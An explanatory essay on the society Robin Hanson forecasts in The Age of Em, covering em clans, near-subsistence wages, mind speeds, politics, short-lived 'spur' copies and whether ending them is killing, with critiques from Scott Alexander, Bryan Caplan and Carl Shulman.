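# Em society and psychology in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em: clans, spurs, mind speeds and personality

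## What ems are and why most would descend from a few people

A brain emulation, or "em", is software that reproduces the signal-processing of one particular human brain, and so that person's memories and habits. Nobody has built one, and futurists and science-fiction writers have argued for decades over whether anyone could and whether the result would be conscious. The economist Robin Hanson sets those questions aside in *The Age of Em* (2016, revised and enlarged in 2018) and forecasts a society in which ems do nearly all paid work. They live in a few hot, dense cities of computer hardware and work most of the time for very low pay, and most are copies of a tiny number of people.

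In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told John Horgan that making an em is like moving old software to a new computer. A programmer can study the old program and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new computer look like the old one, and move the program across without understanding it. To emulate a brain, engineers would need cheap computers, a very fine scan of the brain's cells and connections, and a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. They would not need to know why the brain as a whole thinks.

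This is a stricter standard than imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. The report calls this a simulation. An emulation has the same internal causes as the brain, so it would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

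Ems differ from humans in three ways that drive the rest of the forecast. First, an operator with spare hardware can copy an em exactly. The copy starts with the same memories and habits, and the two diverge only from then on. The scanned human is the "original", and all the ems copied from that person, directly or through other copies, are a "clan". Second, an em can run faster or slower than a human brain, depending on the hardware. Hanson's typical em, a "kilo-em", runs at 1,000 times human speed. Third, an em needs no body. Some ems would operate robots, but most would work in virtual offices and spend their leisure in virtual reality too.

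### Hanson's method

Hanson assumes that cheap ems exist and uses standard results from many academic fields, mostly economics, to work out what their world would be like. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he compared this to looking for keys under the lamppost. He makes whatever simplifying assumptions yield a definite answer, and when a question gets complicated he moves on to the next. He also skips the transition to that world, because he thinks people are easier to predict once they have got used to a new way of life.

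Two of the simplifications matter a great deal. The first is that ems are black boxes. Operators can start, stop, copy, erase, speed up or slow down an em, but cannot redesign it, apart from a limited set of "mind tweaks", small adjustments that require little understanding of the brain. The second is that markets are competitive and governments regulate them lightly. Hanson gave two reasons for this in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*: such a world is easier to analyze, and places with costly rules would lose out to places without them. He describes what would happen if people did little to prevent it, and does not recommend it.

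Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, quotes these figures from the book. Taken at face value, the figures imply about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold, supposing the analysis is worthless when the assumptions fail. "Usefully inform" is a loose standard, and Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand, as Andy Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. Hanson argues that the book is still worth writing because the future deserves at least a hundred books on different scenarios, so any scenario with a 1% chance deserves one.

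Alexander thinks even this modest position relies on an overly favorable view of past forecasting. Most of Hanson's success stories are simple numerical estimates made 10 to 30 years ahead. The only one comparable in scope to The Age of Em is a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins, and Alexander counts just eight of its 28 predictions as even somewhat correct. Watkins correctly predicted that pictures would be sent instantly around the world, but he also predicted strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q because people would find those letters inefficient. That last error is relevant because Hanson often assumes that competition will push ems toward whatever is most efficient.

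### From copying to near-subsistence wages

The wage forecast relies less on assuming efficiency than most of the others. Hanson first set it out in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he used the older word "upload" for an em. He imagines an em contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more copies of her should exist. Someone offers to pay for one. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. If wages are high, she might agree even if the copy has to start out in debt for its hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each one adds another contract lawyer to the market, so pay falls until it reaches the lowest level she will accept on a copy's behalf.

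Even if most em lawyers refused to do any of this, it would make little difference, because a few willing ones are enough, provided there are too many of them to collude on keeping wages up. The others lose their jobs to copies of the willing few, even as the total number of lawyers rises. A trade that no em has trained for isn't safe either. If it pays enough to cover the cost of training, a lender can finance copies to learn it.

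In the io9 interview Hanson breaks the resulting wage into three parts, which one can write as

wage ≈ H + T/n + P

where H is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one em for the job, n is the number of copies that share that training, and P is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. Copying makes the middle term very small. Suppose training takes 20 years of an em's time, and a million copies then share it. Each copy's share of the hardware bill for those years comes to about ten and a half minutes' worth. The last term is small as long as each type of job has at least two good candidates, because either of them can supply as many workers as employers want.

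With only a handful of ems, many jobs would have at most one good candidate. Hanson estimates that this shortage ends once about 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and about 1,000 useful mind tweaks are available. Almost all wages then fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of em hardware and the utilities that support it. This "near-subsistence wage" is far below what a biological human needs to live. Humans also could not move to jobs that suit them better. Hanson told Paula Klein in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that ordinary machines leave people some work because they are so unlike people, whereas ems are close substitutes. Humans would have to retire and live on their investments, if they had any.

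No one has to want a large em population for it to grow this far. In Thomas Malthus's classic account, people have children for their own reasons, and wages fall as a side effect. Bill Woolsey, commenting on Econlib (2016), pointed out that ems have no such drive and wondered who would want so many of them. But as in the contract lawyer's case, somebody can profit by financing a copy as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

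A government could keep em wages high by restricting copying or setting a minimum wage. Hanson accepts that if the number of ems stayed small, they could all be rich, but he doubts that such limits would be enforced. The higher the legal wage, the more a business gains from running hidden copies, so the authorities would have to know what every computer in the world was running. He thinks this global coordination is possible but unlikely to come in time. His forecast of low wages therefore depends partly on politics, and the political part of his argument is weaker than the economic part.

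### Why so few originals

Today, a firm that wants the best tax lawyer in the country often can't hire her because she already works for someone else, so the second-best lawyer, and even the thousandth, can still find work. Alexander illustrates how copying changes this with the example of a company that has a thousand openings for programmers. It finds one very smart, hard-working person and fills every post with her copies.

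Low wages make the effect stronger. Two ems at the same speed cost about the same to run, however good they are at the job. If one gets 10% more done in an hour, its work costs about 9% less per unit, and when pay is already close to the cost of hardware the weaker em has little room to make up the difference by accepting less. Small advantages can therefore decide who gets nearly all the copies. (Which traits confer the advantage is a separate question.)

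Hanson gives different figures for the number of winners. In the book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. In his talk, and in the interviews with Klein and Horgan, most ems are copies of the best "few hundred" humans. These figures are compatible. If 1,000 clans of equal size made up nearly the whole population, about 500 of them would contain half of it, and fewer would be needed if the clans were unequal. A few hundred clans can therefore hold most ems while the top 1,000 include nearly all the large clans. Neither number means much on its own. Hanson says he sometimes picks values for their simplicity, and 1,000 looks like one of those. (This 1,000 is separate from the number of scanned humans at which wages collapse.) In 1994 he thought the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs if scanning stayed expensive, because they would have a long head start in experience.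 His broader claim is that the originals would number in the hundreds or low thousands, out of billions of living people.

Hanson acknowledged in the 1994 essay that copies of one person tend to think alike, which is a handicap in work that depends on new ideas. He expected this to matter less in trades such as contract law, where a large supply of identical workers could build a shared reputation. If much of the em economy needed variety, more clans would survive, and the book treats a much larger number of viable clans as one of its variations.

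### Poverty without hunger

Ems on near-subsistence wages are poor in the sense that they spend nearly all their pay on staying in existence, but they need not live in squalor. They don't eat, and a beautiful virtual room costs very little compared with running the mind inside it. Hanson therefore expects ems to be free of hunger, disease, grime and physical pain, and to have attractive bodies and surroundings. They cannot afford things that take a lot of computation, above all time off at full speed.

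Hanson adds that almost all animals have lived near subsistence, as did almost all humans until a few centuries ago. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist who debated the book with him on Econlib, objected that a middle-class parent would hardly feel better on hearing that their child faced the same fate as most of history's animals. Hanson replied that he was pointing out a relevant fact, and that it wasn't his job to make readers like the em world.

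Caplan's more serious objection is that, although virtual reality makes pain avoidable, an owner could put it back in to make ems work harder. Hanson doubts that this would be profitable. He argues that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labor, and that the best model for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who have other motives. He also thinks slavery would be uncommon, because owning a worker brings little profit when hiring a free one costs barely more than the hardware. Caplan replies that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not, did complex work quickly in fear of their lives. He adds that harsh quotas usually fail because the master doesn't know what each slave can do and ends up punishing people to no purpose, but an em's owner could learn this from the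 record of earlier copies.

One weapons program is weak evidence, as Caplan partly concedes, but he has found a real gap in the wage argument. Virtual comfort is cheap enough that poor ems could live without pain, but whether they would depends on who controls their hardware.

### The assumption that ems come first

All of this requires ems to arrive before other kinds of AI can do most human jobs. Hanson based this expectation on informal conversations with veteran AI researchers, who typically said that their own subfield had made 5 to 10% of the progress needed to reach human ability in 20 years. At that rate, reaching human level would take two to four centuries. He thought ems might take about a century, and that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human level when they appeared.

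In late 2026 that order looks wrong. AI systems that aren't copied from anyone's brain have advanced far faster than Hanson estimated, and they already do much of the desk work he assigned to ems. Brain emulation has also progressed, but from a very low base. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a May 2026 summary of that work, gives three to eight years for emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish, and "likely a few decades" for a human. Newer projects don't change this outlook much. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims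 to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such scans cannot pick out individual neurons, so the result would be a simulation in the sense above.

Alexander had objected in 2016 to Hanson's assumption that ems would arrive before human-level AI. He noted that Hanson set aside formal surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years, yet accepted a few enthusiasts' word on brain scanning. He also observed that inventors usually get a machine working before they understand the equivalent biology, as with the first airplane, which did not flap its wings.

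Hanson responded to the milder worry that AI would follow soon after ems. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he estimated that if ems came at the halfway point, the economy would still have to double about ten times before ordinary AI caught up. If it doubled every month, that would take about ten months, which fast ems would experience as at least ten centuries. The calculation doesn't address the possibility that AI arrives before ems.

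If other software can do the same jobs for less, the em economy loses its reason to exist. Hanson's clans are enormous because each extra copy earns a little more than it costs, and with cheaper software available, no one would make money by running more copies. The link between copying and wages might survive, since Hanson applies it to any robot that factories can make cheaply and that can do what people do. His forecasts about families, death, work and religion would not carry over in the same way, because he derives them from the fact that ems are human minds, and they describe a world where those minds are the cheapest capable workers to copy.

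## Clans, mind speeds and politics

If about a thousand clans made up most of an em population in the trillions, the average clan would have billions of members. Hanson expects clan members to trust one another more than families or identical twins do today. Twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, but two copies of an em also share every memory up to the moment of copying, so each knows exactly what kind of person the other was until then. Outsiders would know the clan well too. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, compares em society to a band of foragers in which everyone knows everyone. An em meeting a particular copy of George for the first time would already have dealt with other Georges for years.

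This trust makes it convenient for clans to handle deals that people now make as individuals or families. A clan could pay to train one em, for example, and recover the money from every copy that benefits. Hanson also expects clans to negotiate with employers on behalf of all their copies and buy goods in bulk. He expects them to invest in the firms where their members work, which would give clan and firm less reason to cheat each other.

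Clans would also solve a legal problem. If a copy made for an hour's work commits fraud and then ends, there is nobody left to punish. Hanson suggests holding the other copies responsible, which would lead the clan to police its own members to protect its reputation. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes the same difficulty with today's AI agents. These can copy, split, merge and vanish, so a court has to work out which AI did the harm before it can hold anyone accountable. Clan liability avoids that question, but it would hold some ems responsible for acts they neither committed nor knew about.

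A clan would have unusually good evidence about how its members' lives turn out. If ten thousand copies have taken a job, a member considering it can look up how many stayed and how the others fared. Hanson imagines clans delivering this advice as a voice in the member's head. His blog post *Help Me Imagine* considers groups of copied people who compare notes on which couples are still together and what they fight about. Each group's experience is more relevant to the others when the groups are more alike, so they might even coordinate which movies they watch and what they eat for dinner. Too much coordination would defeat the purpose, because members can learn almost nothing from an exact copy doing exactly the same things. Teams that develop their own culture also benefit less, since the clan's statistics fit them less closely.

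To protect their unity, clans would keep members from arguing or competing with each other, and mostly from meeting. A work team or a party would normally include only one member of each clan. Research on ordinary families gives this some support. *The role of dominance in sibling relationships* attributes the greater harmony of adult siblings partly to living apart, which gives them fewer occasions to revive old rivalries. But the paper also traces sibling rivalry to conflict over limited resources, which living apart does not remove. Two copies who never meet may still want the same job, and on near-subsistence wages the one who loses may be unable to pay for its hardware.

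### How far twins support the analogy

Identical twins are the closest thing to copies we can study. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma against their own twin. In this game, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The identical twins cooperated more often and more consistently than the fraternal twins.

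*Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* explains that researchers tend to treat greater similarity in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs as a sign of genetic influence, because both kinds of twins normally grow up in the same home. In a game between twins, genes could affect cooperation in several ways, and Segal and Hershberger examined two of them, similarity in IQ and how close the twins felt to each other. If identical twins cooperate because they think alike, em copies should cooperate even better. But if twins cooperate because they have spent their lives together, copies who avoid meeting would lack the main motive.

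The experiment also involved pairs of twins and small stakes. A twin who defects takes something from one person they will keep seeing for years, whereas a clan member who cheats the clan may gain another year of life while spreading the loss over billions of copies, each of whom loses almost nothing. Identical twins may cooperate more than fraternal twins without cooperating enough to share debts and legal guilt, and they generally keep separate bank accounts and careers. The evidence supports Hanson's claim that closer copies cooperate more, but it gives little reason to think that a clan of billions would act as a single unit.

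### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought competition would create the unity that twins lack. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) argues that selection would favor "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to die for the group's aims.

People work much better at some moments than at others, depending on how tired, distracted or bored they are. Shulman suggests that an operator could save an em at its peak, run a copy of that state for each short task, and delete the copy before it tires. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Operators could also teach the same subject to thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the copy that learned most, delete the rest and repeat. Both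 methods require enormous numbers of ems to accept deletion. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in output lets the groups that accept deletion outbid everyone else for computers.

Loyalty could be produced in a similar way. An operator could put copies through staged situations, observe their emulated brains, and keep a saved state that passed every test. Any number of copies could then start work with the same proven motives, and the operator could replace them before experience changed their values. Some ems would accept deletion because they believe they survive in their other copies, and others because they value the cause more than their lives, as some soldiers do. Shulman adds that an em who cares equally about two future copies of herself has a reason to make them care about each other, even if she does not care about copies outside her own line of descent.

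Hanson's most striking example is a war between two powers in which whichever strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. For ordinary people, that loss would be a catastrophe and a strong deterrent. A superorganism could treat it as a routine deletion and replace the lost members with new copies once it had built the hardware.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to achieve and improve coordination less than Shulman supposes. Evolution and human organizations both produce strong loyalty in small groups, such as a team or a firm, but much less in large ones, such as a species or a nation. Resetting every worker to one saved state also discards what the workers learn. Copies that adapt to different jobs can't merge their skills back into one mind, and the em that is best on average may be much worse at each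 job than the specialist. Most of the gains Shulman describes require only contracts and property rights. Before copying, an em could agree that the new copy will begin with certain resources and end when it can no longer cover its expenses. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, so applying them within a clan would take little extra effort.

The point about specialists counts strongly against a superorganism run from a single saved state, but the argument about scale also counts against Hanson's own forecast. If shared values coordinate large groups poorly, it is hard to see why a whole clan, with billions of members in different jobs, should be a reliable unit of finance and politics. Hanson concedes that workers copied from the same intensely trained em would find it somewhat easier to cooperate. That suggests trust would be strongest in smaller branches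 of a clan, among copies who split recently and do similar work. The book lists clan fragmentation as one of its variations.

### The price of speed

Members of the same clan can also live at very different speeds. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than the human rate to at least a million times faster, because a brain does a huge number of simple things at the same time. If each processor handles a thousand neurons in turn, an operator can double the em's speed by buying twice as many processors and giving each one five hundred neurons. In the chapter *Scales*, Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional the "top cheap" speed. Electronics leave a lot of room for ems to run faster than humans. Human nerve fibers carry signals at between 0.5 and 120 meters per second, while circuit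 boards carry them at about half the speed of light, more than a million times faster than the quickest fiber.

A kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it costs 1,000 times as much per clock hour as an em at human speed and gets about 1,000 times as much done. Since an hour of thought costs the same at either speed, cost does not determine how fast ems should run. Hanson bases his estimate of about 1,000 times human speed on how long careers last and how far apart ems can be when they talk.

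On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that the em economy would double about once a month. For a kilo-em, a month lasts 1,000/12, or about 83 subjective years. He rounds this to a century and treats it as roughly a working life, after which the em's mind becomes too inflexible to compete with younger workers. Slower ems' jobs would change before their careers ended. However, this argument allows a wide range of speeds. Today's economy doubles about every 15 years, and people work through two or three doublings. An em would need to run at only about 180 times human speed to experience change at today's pace.

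Conversation sets an upper limit. People's fastest reactions take about a tenth of a second, so a delay shorter than that goes unnoticed. At 1,000 times human speed, a tenth of a subjective second is a ten-thousandth of a second by the clock, in which light travels 30 kilometers. The signal has to go out and the response has to come back, so the other em can be at most 15 kilometers away. In general,

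maximum distance ≈ (speed of light × 0.1 seconds) / (2 × speed-up) ≈ 15,000 km / speed-up

After rounding, the formula gives the same distances as Hanson's talk: 1,000 kilometers for ems at 16 times human speed, 60 kilometers at 256 times, and one meter at 16 million times. Kilo-ems can hold virtual meetings across a large city without moving their brains, but much faster ems have to crowd together. The limit depends on how much delay people will put up with. *Henson On Ems* discusses a forecast by Keith Henson, who allowed two subjective seconds of delay, which gives ems at a million times human speed a community 300 meters in radius. Hanson's stricter standard would give 15 meters. All these distances would be shorter if signals traveled through cables at less than the speed of light.

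To a kilo-em, a van delivering goods 15 kilometers away in 15 minutes seems to take more than ten days, so Hanson expects ems to make most things very close to where they use them.

### Speed as class

Ems who often talk to each other benefit from running at the same speed. A meeting that lasts an hour for one em would last eight hours for an em running eight times faster, unless the slower em temporarily moved to faster hardware. Hanson therefore expects em speeds to clump, with each clump about eight times faster than the one below. His 2012 talk used steps of sixteen, so the ratio is a rough guess, but the case for clumping does not depend on it.

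Bosses would be in the faster clumps. Hanson gives the example of a 341-person firm in which each manager supervises four others. The top three levels contain 21 managers, who spend much of their time in meetings to keep each other informed. One em running 21 times faster could do all 21 jobs and skip those meetings. When this boss needs to speak with a subordinate, the subordinate speeds up for the conversation.

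Fast ems would also tend to be richer and older in subjective years, occupy the expensive central sites, host meetings, and win arguments because they have more time to think of a reply. People today associate most of these things with high status, and Hanson expects ems to do the same. Slow speed would be a mark of retirees and biological humans, neither of whom can compete for work. Since speeds come in clumps, ems would fall into distinct classes. In virtual reality a boss can look as tall as everybody else, but in physical work size would reveal class, because a faster mind suits a smaller body. A kilo-em's body would be only about a millimeter or two tall.

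Ems would be more equal than people today in pay per subjective hour, since nearly all ems would earn close to the cost of their hardware, but much less equal in speed and lifespan. Slow ems might keep some prestige for thinking about the long term, and others might trust a few of them to manage long-term investments.

### Slow retirement

Running slowly is also the cheapest way to go on existing. An em who can no longer earn a living could put its savings into an investment and live on the income, at whatever speed the income will buy:

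affordable speed = (annual return × savings) / yearly cost at human speed

In an example on Slate Star Codex, Alexander supposes that an em has $10, investments return 1% a year, and a year at human speed costs $100. The em earns ten cents a year, which pays for one-thousandth of human speed. It can continue indefinitely at that speed, but a subjective week takes about twenty years. Copies could also pool their savings and keep only one copy, chosen at random. If a thousand copies did this, the survivor would have $10,000, and the annual income of $100 would let it live at full human speed.

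A 1% return is very low for the economy Hanson describes. If investments doubled every month along with the rest of the economy, even the em with $10 could run at about 80% of human speed under the formula. The formula also overestimates very low speeds, because an em has to pay for the memory that stores its mind no matter how rarely the computer updates it. How slow an em can usefully go therefore depends on the balance between memory and computing costs. In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) describes collecting rough figures for the brain's memory and computing capacity at Hanson's request.

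The greater danger is that em civilization will collapse or change beyond recognition first. Hanson thinks the era might last only a year or two of calendar time. A kilo-em would experience two years as two thousand, but a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would experience them as about seventeen and a half hours. Alexander imagines a war in which someone destroys the data centers a couple of subjective minutes after the em retires. Almost any em can afford a slow retirement, but it gives a long life only if institutions run by much faster minds remain stable for thousands of their years.

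### Votes, coalitions and rulers

Elections work badly when voters can copy themselves. Under a rule of one em, one vote, a clan could win by making more voters, and slow ones would be cheapest. If costs are proportional to speed, the hardware that runs one kilo-em could run a million ems at a thousandth of human speed. Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed would be more workable, because a clan would gain no votes by dividing the same hardware among more ems. Officials would need intrusive monitoring to know which ems were running and how fast. Voting power would also be roughly proportional to spending on hardware. A biological human would have a thousandth of a kilo-em's vote, so ten billion humans would have only as much voting power as ten million kilo-ems.

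Under weighted voting, clans could still form alliances against each other. Suppose three equally powerful clans vote on how to divide a city's budget. Two agree to take half each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of them 60% to change sides, and the clan that now gets nothing can make the next offer, so no division is secure. Hanson expects such shifting coalitions to dominate many em cities and firms, with heavy spending on lobbying and frequent policy changes. A few hundred well-organized clans could renegotiate far more easily than millions of separate voters.

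Courts would need protection from the same pressures. *Rules*, the book's chapter on law, suggests that some current legal practices keep coalition politics out of verdicts, including the bans on hearsay and on judging people by statistics about their group. Em law might have to go further, because clans may be better at forming coalitions than families are. Trust within a clan also encourages nepotism, since an em who audits a firm, judges a case or hires for a post may favor another copy of itself. Nearly every large institution would contain members of the same few hundred clans. Hanson expects strong rules against nepotism, and less reliance on professional experts, whose judgments outsiders find hard to check.

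Hanson thinks ems might turn to decision markets, in which speculators bet on what would happen if a government took a particular decision and what would happen if it did not. The government compares the two forecasts before it chooses. Competitive clans and cities might even commit themselves to following the markets. Alexander points out on Slate Star Codex that Hanson invented prediction markets, on which this idea builds, and has promoted them for decades. He reads parts of the book as a manifesto for institutions Hanson already favored. Hanson assumes that competition would select decision markets because they work well, but leaders who stand to lose power to them would have reason to resist.

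Those leaders could be more powerful than any today. A human ruler has limited time and depends on subordinates who may be disloyal. Hanson notes that an em ruler could run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies of itself. It could also reassure citizens by letting copies of them inspect its secrets inside a sealed "safe". Shulman goes further and describes an army, a police force and a civil service all staffed from one saved state, with perhaps one official for every resident. Regular resets would keep the staff's loyalties from drifting. Such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

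Shulman also describes how rival countries might use copies to enforce a treaty. Each would contribute members to joint teams that inspect both territories. Team members would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state so that nobody carried military secrets home. If enough countries joined, the arrangement could grow into a single world authority able to restrict dangerous technology and stop the competition that drives wages down. Hanson considers coordination on that scale unlikely. The book's main scenario assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and it treats stronger global governance only as a variation.

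## Spurs, identity and death

Most of the copies in these clans and firms would live for only a few hours. Hanson calls such a copy a "spur". An em makes a spur for one short task, and afterwards either an operator erases the spur or it retires to a much slower speed. Hanson told Klein that most ems are spurs, and in his forecast they do most of the work.

Hanson writes that an em who makes copies should be willing to take any of the resulting roles, because each copy learns its role only after the copying. Suppose a well-rested accountant makes a spur to check a set of books. Both copies remember agreeing to this. One then learns that it will carry on with its day, and the other that it will check the books and end after about an hour. The spur may leave a short report, which the accountant who carries on can read, but that accountant will never remember doing the work.

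### What a spur saves

Hanson estimates that spurs cut the cost of a task by a factor of two or three. Simple arithmetic gives about the same range. A spur starts rested and stops before it needs sleep or leisure, so it works for nearly all the time it runs. Hanson expects an ordinary em to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, so each hour of its work requires paying for two hours of hardware. With an eight-hour workday, it would be three hours.

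Fatigue limits the length of a spur's task. According to a passage from the book quoted by Slate Star Codex, mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. An hour's work lowers performance by 6%, which takes six minutes of rest to recover. A spur that ends after an hour never takes that break, and it averages about 97% of its fresh performance. Four hours without a break would lower performance by 24%. A ten-minute spur would average more than 99%, but it would spend a larger share of its time reading instructions and writing up results. Hanson concludes that many em tasks, and many spurs, will last about an hour.

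An employer could also keep restarting one saved copy, as Shulman suggested. In Alexander's example, a hospital saves a surgeon after one good night's sleep, and the surgeon never needs another. In the same way, a copy saved after one vacation could work every later shift.

Alternatively, the main copy could go on vacation every day. Alexander imagines one that makes a thousand copies each morning, all of which work for 24 hours before their employer deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation, yet 99.9% of the ems on the payroll are working at any moment. (If the fatigue figures are right, these shifts are much too long, because a loss of 0.1% a minute would take performance below zero within 24 hours.) In his talk, Hanson gives the example of a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the past 20 years. Each day a thousand copies of the plumber did a two-hour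 job and one of them went on to the next day, so there were 2,000 hours of plumbing for every 22 hours of anything else.

A main copy that vacations all day still uses 24 hours of hardware. If it makes only 24 one-hour spurs, each hour of work takes two hours of hardware, the same as for an em who works 12 hours a day. The scheme saves money only when many copies share the same rest. Running the vacation faster doesn't save money, because a subjective week costs about the same at any speed.

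Someone in Hanson's audience thought the plumbers would surely notice that something was wrong. Hanson answered that they would know the facts if anyone asked, but would be fooling themselves, much as people today talk themselves into being content to go to work every morning.

Using spurs means losing what they learn. People learn something even from a dull job, but ems would have to pay extra for that. Hanson told Fitch that ems would choose a few things to learn from and do without the rest. The choice should depend on an em's future. If an employer is about to make a million copies of an em, that em should do the instructive jobs itself, because every copy will inherit the lesson. An em that has little left to learn can leave almost everything to spurs. Fitch describes a compromise in which a plumber makes a hundred spurs and only the one with the most constructive day carries on, so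 the plumber keeps the most useful 1% of the day's experience.

Forgetting also causes trouble with other people. A client who explains a problem to a spur will be annoyed if the main copy later knows nothing about it. Hanson's solution is to copy whole teams, whose members work together and then end or retire together.

### Secrets and the safe

Forgetting is an advantage in some jobs. An em could confide in a counselor's spur, knowing it would end before it could tell anyone. A police spur could search private records and, if it found no crime, end without revealing what it had read.

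The "safe" that em rulers could use to reassure citizens also depends on spurs. It lets out only one bit of information, a yes or a no. Hanson imagines a president who wants to invade Iraq for reasons that are state secrets. The president and a doubtful citizen each put a copy of themselves in the safe. The president's copy explains the reasons, and the citizen's copy reports whether they persuaded her. The citizen outside still doesn't know the reasons, but if the answer is yes, she knows they persuaded someone who had all her values and doubts a moment ago. Her copy can't come out, because it now knows the secret.

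The president's copy might lie or leave things out. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggested that the listener would allow for this and rely mostly on facts she could check from data sources inside the safe. Repetition is a harder problem, because a president who could hold the meeting a thousand times, with a fresh copy of the citizen and a new argument each time, could release only the answer he wanted. To rule this out, the citizen would need proof that the meeting took place only once, on hardware the president did not control. Fitch mentions a similar danger, that someone might misuse an em's "undo" button to seduce or coerce it.

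### The forgotten party

The safe also requires the citizen to send a copy of herself into a room that it will never leave. Hanson explains why ems might be comfortable with this by comparing it to a party where someone takes a drug at the start that will prevent them from ever remembering the evening. Toward the end, they might think they are about to die, since the person who wakes up the next day will have no memory of them. Or they might think that person is still them, with one evening missing. Hanson predicts that ems will take the second view and see a spur that ends as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember.

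How much an ending matters would then depend on which other copies exist. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, quotes Hanson comparing ems to software. Erasing the last copy of a valuable program might be an enormous loss, but erasing a typical copy is a very small one. Similarly, deleting an em copy made a few hours ago would usually be a small loss, while erasing every copy of a trained em might be a great one. Hanson suggests that ems might mock humans for being squeamish about this. Em courts could consult an erased em's close copies about what it would have wanted.

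Hanson also expects that ems would usually have a right to suicide. An em could then leave a life it no longer found worth living, which gives some support to his claim that most ems would value their lives. A spur could use this right to end early, but it would have no right to continue past its allotted time.

Hanson is less sure what ems would identify with, and told Fitch he had struggled with how they would feel about their own copies. People readily accept their past and future selves as the same person, but copies who exist at the same time might see each other as competitors. He expects most ems to feel secure in their clan and so to focus on identifying with a particular job, team and group of associates. He leaves open whether the sense of being the same person would fade gradually as copies diverged or drop in steps.

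If identity fades gradually, a spur's hour apart from its original makes a negligible difference, but if identity drops in steps, the moment of copying is an obvious place for a step. Hanson says that copying events define identity and that newly copied teams quickly create their own cultures. A team of spurs might therefore have its own identity and culture to lose by the end of the day.

### Why ems might accept ending

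Hanson predicts that ems would accept the ending of spurs because a competitive world selects for that attitude, "not because it's philosophically correct." This is a forecast about what ems would believe, so it could be right even if ending a spur were a form of killing.

The forecast follows from the cost of labor. Ems who are horrified by spurs will refuse to make them, so their work will cost two or three times as much as that of ems who agree to, and employers will copy someone else. Hanson predicted in 1994 that evolution among uploads would favor those who value life even when it is hard or short.

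As with the contract lawyers, a few willing people are enough, and some already exist. In *What counts as death*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky writes that if someone vaporized him and made a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting. He would care about his copies as he cares about his future selves, although in another sense he would be none of them.

But an em who agrees in the morning to make a spur may feel differently as the spur with ten minutes left. Employers can see whether a clan's spurs finish their work and end without trouble, but they have much less reason to care whether the spurs are calm about it, and the main copy will not remember how they felt. A clan whose spurs silently dreaded the end could therefore compete just as well as one whose spurs did not mind.

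Reason objects that spurs would be fully aware, with identities of their own, and that ending them would be likely to cause conflict. It adds that spurs who wanted to rebel could do little to save themselves, because they would have only enough energy and computing time for their tasks. Hanson expects ems to agree to spend some time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality, so a spur who saw an unexpected chance to escape might suspect a test. These constraints make open revolt unlikely, so the absence of revolt is poor evidence that spurs accept their endings. Selection gives good reason to expect that ems will be willing to make spurs, but weaker reason to expect that those spurs will be content to end.

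### Whether ending a spur is killing

Even if every em sincerely accepted ending, that would not show that ending was harmless. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a related point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage quoted in Moore and Gottlieb's *Never forget where you came from*. Evolution would have given animals a special concern for their own future whether or not that concern was justified. An evolutionary explanation of an attitude therefore neither supports nor undermines it, but it does mean that we can't defend the attitude by saying that everyone shares it. Ems selected for not minding would say that ending is not death whether or not this was true. Likewise, the horror that most humans feel at the idea does not prove that ending is death.

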